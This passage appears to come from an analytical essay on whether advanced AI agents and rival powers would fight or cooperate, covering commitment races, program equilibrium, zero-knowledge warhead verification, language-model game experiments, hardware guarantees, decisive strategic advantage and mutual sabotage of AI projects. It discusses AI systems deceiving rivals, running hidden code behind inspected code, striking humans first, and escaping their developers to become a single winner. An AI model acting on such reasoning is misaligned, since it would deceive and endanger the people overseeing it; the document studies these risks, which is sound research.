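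Clifton and colleagues give three reasons why capable AI systems might still fail to share information or make binding promises. Early systems might not know how, or they might fall behind their rivals while they worked on it. Both reasons should disappear with technological maturity, but the third, computational limits, could remain. A civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many things that another could learn it only by running enormous simulations, and might not be able to check that the information was genuine. Partial progress could even make conflict worse, because agents better at making credible threats might make more of them.

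Even agents that could disclose and commit perfectly could still miscoordinate. Suppose A and B each decide whether to stay flexible or commit to a division that favours itself, before learning the other's choice. The table uses the earlier range of 0.5 to 0.7. If both commit, their demands add up to more than the prize and they fight.

| | B stays flexible | B commits |
|---|---|---|
| A stays flexible | A gets 0.60, B gets 0.40 | A gets 0.55, B gets 0.45 |
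| A commits | A gets 0.65, B gets 0.35 | War: A gets 0.50, B gets 0.30 |

Committing to its demand is the better choice for each side if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to commit. If both think so, both commit and they go to war, even though both sides would have accepted either demand on its own.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents may feel pressure to make such commitments as early as possible. An agent that chooses only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation came about, will threaten others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to a credible threat if resisting would be worse. Among such agents, whoever commits first can therefore exploit those who have not. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver can win by visibly throwing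 out the steering wheel, but if both do this at the same time, they crash.

An agent is first here if it commits before learning about the other's commitment, regardless of which commitment came earlier in time. Two civilisations a million light years apart could therefore both be first, since each could commit before they had exchanged any messages, or even before it knew that the other existed.

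Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both resolve to punish bullying but define it differently. One thinks it is bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope to gain. When they meet, their commitments force them into all-out war.

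Two standards for dividing a prize can recommend similar splits. Suppose A and B get nothing without a deal, A values its share in proportion to its size, and B values its share at the square root of its size. Nash's rule gives A 66.7% of the prize, and Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives A 61.8%. If A insists on the first figure and B on the second, they will fight over a difference of about 5% of the prize.

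A more intelligent agent can foresee such disasters more easily and design better commitments. But an agent that thinks for longer also learns more about what others have committed to, and if it responds only to consequences, it will adjust to their demands. It therefore has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking. Kokotajlo adds that AI systems may be able to make lasting commitments far more easily than humans can, by altering their own code.

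Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, has suggested a way to resist unfair demands without always going to war. An agent sometimes accepts an unfair demand, but rarely enough that the other side gains nothing by making it. In the table above, suppose B thinks 0.6 is a fair share for A, but A demands 0.65. If B accepts slightly less than two-thirds of the time and fights otherwise, A expects slightly less than 0.6 and would have done better to ask for the fair share. This should deter deliberate bullies. Agents may still honestly disagree about what is fair, but in this example the chance of war is about a third, whereas it would be certain if B always refused.

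Opinions differ on how much of the problem remains. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that agents should avoid simulating each other until they had committed. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thinks the proposal might stop a small clash between commitments from becoming a disaster. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid most catastrophic conflict but finds the usual arguments for this unconvincing.

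Incompatible commitments can still cause war between technologically mature agents. Mature agents have plenty of time to think, but they may have made irrevocable commitments long before they matured. Two powers that mature out of contact have also had no chance to agree on a standard of fairness. Fallback agreements, including safe Pareto improvements, might limit the damage when commitments clash.

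### Agents that do not mind fighting

All of these explanations assume that both sides would prefer some peaceful outcome to war. Clifton and colleagues describe two kinds of agent for which this assumption might fail. A purely spiteful agent acts as if its only aim were to make another agent worse off. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent indefinitely than accept anything except its preferred settlement. Two unforgiving agents with different preferences would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, without having chosen to.

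Clifton and colleagues think such extreme cases are unlikely, but milder versions still narrow the bargaining range. Suppose both sides count each unit that the other loses as a gain of s units for themselves. If war costs each of them c, the range has a width of

2c(1 − s)/(1 + s)

When c is 0.1, the width is 0.2 if neither side is spiteful and 0.07 if s is 0.5. It falls to zero when s is 1, that is, when each side cares as much about harming the other as about its own gains. If only A is spiteful, some room for agreement remains as long as A cares at all about its own gains.

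Spite can develop without anyone intending it. If a training process selects the AI systems that score highest relative to their opponents, a system can succeed by giving up some of its own score to lower its opponents' scores by more. Evolutionary theorists have described similar pressures in nature. An AI system might also learn from humans a bias towards conflict that those humans would reject on reflection.

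Technological maturity does little to change spiteful preferences. A mature agent could presumably edit spite out of its own mind, but a spiteful agent might not want to. Competition might eliminate agents that waste resources on revenge, though it could also favour agents whose threats of revenge are believed.

### Whether AIs and humans could keep the peace

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses the bargaining model to argue that some of the usual causes of peace may be missing between AIs and humans. The paper concerns AI systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. It considers three problems: disagreement about who would win, shifts in power, and a lack of shared limits on how to fight.

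Goldstein expects AIs and humans to disagree about their odds of winning because AI capabilities are hard to measure, test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and no such war has ever happened. They might also analyse the same evidence differently, and many humans might not believe that an AI could be a serious opponent. This is plausible, but uncertainty alone does not cause war in the model. Both sides can be equally unsure and still reach a deal if their estimates of the odds are similar. War requires those estimates to differ by more than the combined losses from fighting, which could be very high for a society that depends on AI.

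The argument from shifting power fits the model better. AI capabilities may improve quickly and in sudden jumps, so humans would be in the position of B in the worked case, with a reason to attack while they still could. An AI that expected this might strike first. However, the result depends on each side losing fairly little in a war. If each side lost 0.3 instead of 0.1, humans could secure only 0.3 by fighting now but might get up to 0.5 by bargaining later, so they would have no reason to attack. Goldstein suggests limiting how fast AI capabilities grow, which would make the shift smaller, and increasing trade between humans and AIs, which would give both sides more to lose in a war.

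The third problem concerns focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for conspicuous limits that each side expects the other to respect, such as a border or a ban on nuclear weapons. AIs may have no cities, civilians or territory that humans could spare in return for AIs sparing ours, and their data centres may be inside human cities. In Goldstein's example, each side should limit its attacks only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

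The lack of focal points for limiting a war is a good reason to expect a war to escalate, but a weaker reason to expect one to start. In Fearon's model, a more destructive war has a wider bargaining range, so the lack of limits might discourage both sides from fighting. Creating focal points, for example by giving AIs a territory of their own, would then make war less destructive but might make it slightly more tempting.

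Goldstein excludes AI systems that are far more powerful than humans, because they would lose so little by fighting that strategic models would no longer be of much interest. The model still allows for peace in that case, but on very poor terms for humans. If an AI had a 0.99 chance of winning and war damage would reduce its payoff by only 0.001, it would reject any deal that left humans with more than 1.1% of the total.

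## Proving intentions and making binding agreements

Rational agents may fight because they hide their strength, commit themselves to incompatible demands, or cannot trust each other's promises. Governments have weak remedies for all three, since no leader can look inside another's mind. Software agents might have much stronger remedies. They could prove facts about their forces without revealing where those forces are, read one another's code, or build a joint successor to enforce a treaty. Each of these could raise B, the attacker's potential gain from bargaining, in the attack condition.

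### Proving a fact without giving away the secret

A power that hides its retaliatory fleets wants rivals to know that the fleets exist but not where they are. A zero-knowledge proof might help, because it shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) trace the idea to Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff in the 1980s. Any mathematical proof can take this form if certain problems are as hard as cryptographers think.

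*A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) illustrates the idea with marbles. Alice wants to show Bob that two bags hold the same number of marbles without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets and puts the same large, random number of marbles in both buckets of each pair. Bob picks nine pairs and checks them. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts both. If the totals match, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob learns almost nothing about that number because he doesn't know how many marbles were already in the buckets.

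If the bags differ, Alice can cheat only by rigging one pair in advance and hoping that Bob leaves it until last. This works one time in ten, or one time in 100,000 if they run the whole procedure five times.

The real purpose was to check nuclear warheads before dismantling. An inspector needs to know that a warhead is genuine, but an image made with neutrons would reveal its secret design. The protocol, published in Nature as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), compares the warhead with a reference that both sides accept as genuine. Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out how it works:

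1. The owner secretly preloads two arrays of detectors with the negative of the reference warhead's neutron image.
2. The inspector chooses at random which array to use on the reference and which to use on the warhead being tested.
3. Neutrons pass through both objects, and each detector adds the new count to the one it already holds.
4. If the two objects match, the image and its negative cancel out, and the inspector sees a blank picture with some statistical noise.

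Suppose every detector should end at a count of 5,000, and a genuine warhead lets 1,200 neutrons reach one of them. The owner preloads that detector with 3,800. If someone has removed plutonium and 1,500 neutrons get through, the total is 5,300. That is 300 too high, well beyond the usual noise of about 70.

An owner with a fake warhead could preload one array to suit the fake, but half the time the inspector would use that array on the reference and see a mismatch. The fake would have a one in 32 chance of passing five rounds. In simulations, Glaser and colleagues could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) showed in an experiment that a test could confirm two real objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

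The method covers only what the owner presents for inspection. It can show that 100 warheads are genuine, but not that the owner has no others hidden elsewhere. Mature powers would face the same difficulty. A power might be able to prove that it has at least 22 hidden fleets, as deterrence requires, but it would find it much harder to prove that it has no more than 22, as a disarmament treaty requires.

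### Disclosure with conditions attached

The ability to prove one's strength is sometimes enough to make every power's strength known. Suppose powers have strengths from 1 to 10, and rivals treat any power that stays silent as average. Those with strengths of 6 to 10 gain by proving it. Rivals then infer that a silent power has a strength of 1 to 5, with an average of 3, so powers at 4 and 5 prove their strength too. This continues until every power has done so except the weakest, which has nothing to gain by it.

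The process stops if proving strength also creates a weakness. In an example from Clifton and colleagues, one side privately knows its chance of winning a war and the details of a secret military technology. If it cannot prove its chance of winning without revealing the technology, it may prefer to reveal neither. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) studied conditional disclosure as a solution. One side reveals its secrets only if the other has already bound itself to a particular agreement, such as settling the dispute by a lottery with the same odds as the war and never using the secrets to do harm.

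In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.75 and B put A's chance at 0.5, so they could find no deal. If A's disclosure persuades B that 0.75 is right, and war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, both will prefer any deal that gives A a share between 0.65 and 0.85 over war.

DiGiovanni and Clifton found that agents with these abilities always have an equilibrium that wastes nothing. To reach it, the agents might make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another in isolation, and receive only the information needed for a bargain. But B must already be unable to break its promise when A reveals anything, so conditional disclosure depends on a way to make binding commitments.

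### Agreements between programs

One way to make a promise binding is to write it in code that others can read. In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) considered players who each submit a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move. The table shows a prisoner's dilemma, with A's payoff first, using payoffs from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026).

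| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the players don't have access to each other's programs, each gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 0, so neither has a reason to change. This is a program equilibrium, a set of programs where no player can gain by changing only their own.

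Reading code makes cooperation possible without a court or a second round, but it does not guarantee cooperation, because two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure against the others' harshest play. In this game, that minimum is 0. In one equilibrium, B always cooperates and A defects half the time, so A averages 2.5 and B averages 0.5. Readable code can enforce this unequal deal as firmly as the equal one. The players still have to settle which programs to submit, and they could race to commit to the ones that favour them.

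Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a single comment to one program would make the other defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Two civilisations would have almost no chance of independently writing the same program.

### Cooperation without identical code

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) describes programs that look for a mathematical proof of what their opponent will do. A simple version cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit this program.

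Two copies of a program that cooperates only if it can prove the other will cooperate do cooperate with each other. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, which says that if a system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Take the statement "both programs cooperate". If it had a proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify that reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove the statement, and both programs cooperate. This also works when the programs can search only for proofs up to a certain length, if the limit is high enough.

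Small changes to such programs can have surprising effects. Duclaux and colleagues examined a more trusting program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. Two copies of this program defect against each other, because Löb's theorem now makes defection provable. Against the suspicious program described above, the trusting program cooperates while its opponent defects, so the trusting side gets −1. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gives other cases in which programs unexpectedly cooperate or defect despite full access to each other's code.

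Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses simulation instead of proof. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how its opponent would respond to it and copies that response. If the probability is 1% and two such programs meet, the chain of simulations runs for about 100 steps on average before one program cooperates outright. Every program in the chain then copies that cooperation.

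Simulation gets harder with more than two players, as *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) explains. With three players, each program has to simulate two others. If each program still has a 1% probability of cooperating outright, each simulation starts an average of 1.98 new ones, so the process may never end. To ensure that it ends, each program would have to cooperate outright at least half the time, which others could exploit. A shared source of random numbers can avoid this by making all the simulations stop at the same step, but a large group of rivals would have to set it up in advance.

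### Experiments with language models

Researchers have begun to test whether AI systems can use open code in practice. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave language models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the strategies' names were hidden and 84% when every name in the code was scrambled.

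Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of another model, Kimi K2, write programs to play against each other. Over ten stages, each copy could read its opponent's previous program before writing a new one. They told some copies to maximise their score, some to do so without deception, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. When more successful types became more common, populations of cooperators and populations of deceivers were both stable in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the plain score-maximisers took over.

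An accuracy of 88% would be far too low for a treaty between superpowers, since both sides would read each other correctly only about 77% of the time. But the 88% comes from 2025 models, and a mature agent should do much better.

Plain language may be easier to work with than code. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) wrote nine strategies as short documents. A language model read each pair and decided whether the first player, who held 60 units, would share them equally or keep them all. A strategy that shared only with those who would share with it scored highest, with 59.1 points. Always sharing scored 48.1, and always keeping everything came last with 40.4. Two other models agreed with at least 96% of the 81 decisions.

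Glass has in mind a meeting between civilisations in which the stronger one decides how to treat the weaker. The result gives a strong power some reason for restraint if it may one day meet a stronger one, but much less if it expects to stay the strongest, because every strategy in the tournament spent half its time in the weaker position. The tournament also used a neutral model to interpret all the documents. When two strategies each share only if the other would, sharing and taking are both consistent with the text, and the model happened to choose sharing.

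*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compared ways of encouraging cooperation among six language models in four games. A mediator made moves for players who chose to delegate to it, following a plan that everyone could read. Contracts set payments between players based on their moves. The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved, first in an evenly mixed population and then after the more successful models had become more common.

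| Arrangement | Mixed population | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repeated play | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Self-interested agents can therefore cooperate well when something reliably enforces their agreements. In the experiment, the researchers' software enforced the agreements, but rival superpowers would have to build an enforcer that neither could corrupt.

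### Making failed bargains less destructive

Agents with all these tools could still make incompatible demands. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer have proposed safe Pareto improvements, which change how agents carry out a conflict so that none can end up worse off than under the original bargaining, however that would have gone.

In the earlier example of two sides that could commit to demands, war gave A 0.50 and B 0.30. Suppose they agree to bargain as they otherwise would, but to replace any war with a division of 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B. Each gains 0.10 if there would have been a war, and neither loses otherwise. They do not have to agree on whose demand is fair or how likely a war is.

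But keeping the bargaining unchanged is difficult. Once a clash is harmless, each side does better by committing to its demand, whatever the other does. Both would then commit, and A would always get 0.60, less than the 0.65 it got when only A committed, so the change would no longer be safe for A. Each side therefore needs a representative that bargains as though the harmless division were a real war, and must prove to the other side that it has one. Clifton and colleagues note that this requires strong abilities to commit and disclose.

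Surrogate goals apply a similar idea to threats. Designers would make an AI respond to a threat to do something harmless, such as simulating clouds, just as it would respond to a threat against what they really value. If someone carried out the harmless threat, little harm would follow. A threatener would choose the harmless target only if it believed that the AI would give in just as readily.

### Merging into one agent

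In the most complete kind of agreement, the rivals would replace themselves with a successor they build together. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, and others have suggested that AI systems could build one that pursues a combination of their goals, then give it everything they own. Clifton and colleagues describe a similar "value handshake", in which the successor's goal is to follow a treaty.

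The sides would have to choose the combination carefully. Suppose the successor maximises 0.6 times A's satisfaction plus 0.4 times B's. If each side's satisfaction is proportional to the resources spent on its aims, the successor will spend everything on A's aims, because each unit spent there adds more to the total. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling adds the same amount, the successor will spend 60% on A's aims and 40% on B's. In the proportional case, the sides could instead write their shares of the resources into the treaty.

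Two powers that merged into one agent could stop giving up output to stay dispersed, provided no other rival was in range. If each could produce 100 but gave up 30 to stay dispersed, merging would raise their combined output from 140 to 200. Neither would remain as a separate agent that could break the agreement.

The handover would be dangerous, since a side that gave up its forces first could not defend itself if the other changed its mind. The sides could transfer their forces in small alternating steps to limit this risk. If the sides were in different galaxies, the successor would also have to run as separate copies that could not consult each other for millions of years, and the copies' goals might diverge.

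A complete merger of all the rivals ends the standoff by creating a singleton. A successor that only prevented conquest might leave the powers independent in other respects. If only two of three equal powers merged, the third would face a rival twice its size, which might give it a reason to attack before the merger was finished.

### Checking that the inspected code is running

An agent could show its rivals peaceful code while different code controlled its weapons. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if each player can always replace its program with one that behaves differently but looks the same to the other, the only stable outcomes in which players don't randomise are those of the ordinary game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players still defect.

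Imperfect inspection can be enough to deter cheating. With the payoffs above, a player who secretly substitutes a defecting program gets 3 if the other player misses the change and 0 if they detect it. Keeping the agreement gives 2, so cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is above one-third. But if a successful betrayal were worth 100, the chance of detection would have to be above 98%.

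*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) shows how far present engineering is from this. It discusses a proposed system in which each AI chip would carry a separate processor, inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, that could make verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do. States could use the system to check that others were following rules on AI development.

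Existing security chips would probably not be good enough, because companies design them for commercial threats and rush them to market. Rivals would also worry about backdoors. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two distrustful blocs could each make a security processor for the same device, and the device would shut down if the two processors disagreed. The blocs would still need an enclosure that both trusted, and physical defences are harder to verify than software.

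Someone would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one device in 1,000. If the tests never miss a compromised device, the chance of catching at least one depends on how many devices are compromised.

| Compromised devices | Chance that testing finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99% |

Random testing is therefore much better at preventing large-scale cheating than at stopping a single bad device, even though one might be enough to steal a powerful AI model. Aarne and Petrie propose several other layers of protection, including continuous oversight of factories and searches by intelligence agencies. They also assume that the threat of retaliation for detected violations would deter cheating, so the system would supplement deterrence rather than replace it.

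Mature agents could presumably examine hardware far more thoroughly, or build it together with each side watching every step. They would still have to search for undeclared hardware. A power could submit an honest agent for inspection while hiding a copy with different goals and its own forces near another star. Rivals might find the copy if they could put sensors everywhere, but those sensors would also reveal the hidden fleets that the power relies on for retaliation.

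Some civilisations may also be too complicated to check without enormous simulations, and even very short programs can be hard to predict. Duclaux and colleagues could not determine the outcome of some contests between programs only a few lines long. One program's move depended on proving that the other's search would fail, and nobody knows whether a short enough proof exists.

### Stronger promises and stronger threats

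A tool that makes promises believable does the same for threats. Suppose a power demands 20 from its neighbour and threatens to do 50 of damage if the neighbour refuses, which would also do 10 of damage to itself. If nobody believes the power would accept that harm, it has no reason to make the threat. Now suppose it can bind itself to carry out the threat, and the neighbour has a 70% chance of giving in. The power gains 14 − 3 = 11 on average by making the threat, but the two sides together lose 18 on average because of the 30% chance that the neighbour refuses and the threat is carried out.

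With perfect commitment and disclosure, the neighbour might be able to prove beforehand that it would never give in, which would remove the reason to threaten it.

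## Whether rivals would reach technological maturity together

Treaties, inspections and hidden fleets can keep the peace only if rival powers still exist. If one power subdues the rest before they have prepared their defences, there will be no standoff, and mature defences will protect only the winner. Whether this happens depends on how far ahead the leader gets and on what its rivals can do before it uses its lead to subdue them.

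### How one power could pull ahead

One power might gain a lead large enough for complete domination, which Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. The usual account of how this could happen starts with AI systems that do AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI now writes most of the code at the companies that build it, and predicts that AI will take over most of their research and development within a few years. Each system could then help build its successor, and years of progress might happen in months.

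Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call fully automated AI research an "intelligence recursion". In their example, a developer runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Progress would not become a million times as fast, because experiments would still take time, but even a tenfold speedup would fit a decade of AI development into one year. AI researchers disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will happen, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

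Faster AI research helps a conqueror only if it leads to better weapons or defences. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, give the example of submarines, which deter nuclear attack because they are hard to find. Suppose AI makes undersea sensing research ten times as fast by 2030. Before the last of twelve planned American submarines began its first patrol, sensing technology would be fifty years beyond the level once expected for the end of that submarine's service. A rival that could find every submarine would have a much better chance of disarming its enemy, which lowers the first-strike threshold.

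Fearon doubts that such breakthroughs would work, because even a superintelligence might struggle to overcome countermeasures. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis. As in other cases of shifting power, the side that expects to fall behind has a reason to fight early.

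The leader also has a reason to hurry, because once its rivals mature, it may never be able to take what it has not already taken. The more confident it is that mature defences will hold, the more reason it has to attack early.

There is some historical evidence that leaders can resist this temptation. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, although it was the only nuclear power for four years. But a few nuclear bombs in the 1940s would not have given it lasting control of the world, so this is weak evidence about what a leader in superintelligence would do.

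### What a three-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every T months, a lead of L months makes the leader 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. The table shows this for a three-month lead.

| Doubling time | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 |
| 6 months | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 8 |
| Half a month | 64 |

A three-month lead is minor if capability doubles every four months, but it could become enormous if the leader automates its research first. Suppose both sides double their capability every four months until they can automate research, which makes progress ten times as fast. The leader automates research three months before the follower and makes 30 months of ordinary progress in that time. When the follower automates its own research, the leader is about 180 times as capable.

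Whether a lead is enough for conquest depends on the offence-defence balance. At the illustrative ratio of 30 to one used earlier for projectiles and laser stations, and with both sides devoting the same share of their capability to the war, a three-month lead would be decisive only if capability doubled at least every 19 days. At one to one, almost any lead would be enough. These figures also assume that capability converts directly into military strength, but the leader would have to build factories and weapons, which might take longer than its lead lasts.

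Bostrom gives a similar example, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote. An AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, after which its own work drives most of its improvement. It then needs three more months to become strongly superintelligent. A developer with a six-month lead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover, which Bostrom thinks would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage. If the lead is three months, the rival reaches the crossover just as the leader finishes. If it is one month, the rival passes the crossover two months before the leader finishes.

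### Attack time against defence time

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein focus on whether the leader can attack before its rival can defend itself. In the simplest model in *The Polarity Problem*, one power wins if

A < L + D

where A is the time the leader needs to prepare an attack, L is how far the rival lags behind, and D is the time the rival needs to prepare a defence. If the rival is three months behind and needs one month to prepare its defence, the leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less than four months.

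The chance of a single winner can be very sensitive to these times. If L, A and D average 60, 6 and 3 days, with a few days' uncertainty in each, a single winner is almost certain. If they average 15, 30 and 3 days, the chance is about 0.3%.

Unlike Bostrom, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein find that the speed and shape of AI progress matter only if they change one of these three times. This is because their model assumes that a completed defence works against any attacker, however capable. That assumption is close to the strong claim about prepared powers. If a leader 180 times as capable could break a completed defence, Bostrom's concern about widening gaps would apply again.

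They tentatively expect attack to take less time than either defence or the lag, which would mean a single winner. Their main evidence on attack and defence times comes from cybersecurity, where Garfinkel and Dafoe showed that the attacker's early advantage can reverse as both sides invest more. This is weak evidence about attacks that would also have to disable factories, armies and people.

A leader that can win may still choose not to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, peace at 60 and a failed attack at 50. It should attack if its chance of success is above 0.2. If retaliation or lost trade made failure worth zero, the leader would need a chance above 0.6. In the model, harsher penalties for failure therefore make it more likely that several powers survive.

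More rivals have the same effect, because the leader has to defeat every one of them. If it has a 0.9 chance of beating each of five rivals, and the outcomes are independent, its chance of beating all five is only 0.59. A power that is unsure whether it is ahead also has more reason to prepare a defence, since a hidden leader might strike first.

The model leaves out peaceful bargaining because Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think a leader could not be trusted to keep an agreement. The tools described earlier for making agreements binding might solve this, but only if they are ready before the leader is.

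Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also argue that several superintelligent agents would probably be safer for humanity than one. Suppose each agent has a 10% chance of sharing human values. With ten independent agents, there is a 65% chance that at least one shares them, and humans might gain some influence by joining a coalition. However, if developers use similar methods, their agents may all fail in the same way, which would keep the chance close to 10%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that lasting conflict between the agents could also kill many humans, which might make a single agent the safer option.

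### Why a lead might not last

Current leads are short, at least among models the public can use. Much of the evidence compares closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months from January 2026, on an index that combines many tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study of hacking and related skills by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

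*How far behind are open models?* estimates that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on material similar to the public tests, so the private figures may be closer to the real gap.

None of these figures directly measures one state's lead over another. A rival state's closed models may be better than its open ones, and the leading companies have internal models that outsiders cannot test. Followers may also be keeping up partly by learning from the leaders' public models. If the leaders stopped releasing their best systems, the gap could widen at a critical time.

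*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives several reasons why the first state to build human-level AI might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Progress may be gradual, in which case a state would need to be fifteen steps ahead rather than one. Extra data and computing power may bring smaller and smaller improvements, which would make it easier to catch up than to pull away. Military strength may continue to depend on having large numbers of drones and other weapons, which take time to build.

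Rivals can also steal the leader's work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a five-level scale of cybersecurity, on which only the highest level would stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three. A rival that steals a model and has enough chips to run it can close a gap of many months in a day. But theft may get harder, because advanced AI could help the leader find flaws in its security.

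Their last reason is that an intelligence explosion might leave no human group in control of the leading AI. This is a good argument against racing, but it does little to show that several powers would survive, because an AI that escaped its developers could itself become the single winner.

Weaker powers can also combine. Three followers are together stronger than a leader twice as capable as each of them, but it would take at least nine to outmatch a leader eight times as capable. The followers would have to trust one another with their best technology, and many copies of a weaker AI may be unable to do what a better one can.

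### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Rivals do not have to catch up if they can stop the leader. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a situation they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect other states to sabotage its project. Rivals would have a reason to act because they would feel threatened whether the state succeeded or lost control of its AI. If every state understood this, each might hold back from making such a bid.

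MAIM is mainly deterrence by denial, because sabotage would stop a project before it succeeded. This makes it different from mutual assured destruction, which its name recalls. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how the responses might escalate.

| Step | What a rival might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and spy on their devices and buildings |
| Covert sabotage | Steal models, secretly degrade their training or make chips fail more often |
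| Open cyberattack | Delete code or disable data centres and their power plants |
| Physical attack | Strike data centres or their power plants |
| Wider conflict | Strike many data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

They think a state would find it very hard to protect its project. Data centres above ground cannot currently withstand hypersonic missiles. Building them deep underground would take three to five times as long and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, rivals could still use hackers and insiders.

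To keep the arrangement stable, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other how they would respond at each step. They also recommend building data centres far from cities, agreeing not to fortify them, and allowing inspections that distinguish ordinary services from dangerous projects. AI inspectors might eventually check a site and report only whether it was following the rules. The hardware-enabled guarantees described earlier could serve a similar purpose.

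Sabotage works as a deterrent only if rivals can see what to sabotage. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that seeing this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm leaves fewer traces. The efficiency of R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in bursts that are over before intelligence agencies understand them, and work spread over many laboratories is hard to follow. Spying can itself provoke a crisis, particularly because a state that watches a rival's project can also steal from it.

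Missing a rival's automated push for superintelligence could be disastrous, and so could attacking over a false alarm. Suppose there is a 1% chance in any year that a rival has begun such a push, and that intelligence agencies would detect 95% of real attempts but also raise a false alarm in 5% of the years without one. Only about 16% of their alarms would be real. A state that attacked after every alarm would usually hit a harmless project, while one that waited for certainty might act too late.

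Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry more about escalation. As projects become better protected against hacking and spies, missiles may be the only way left to threaten them, and a strike on the wrong data centre could lead to nuclear war. They add that better algorithms and more distributed computing will eventually make large data centres unnecessary, so MAIM could delay superintelligence but probably not prevent it for good.

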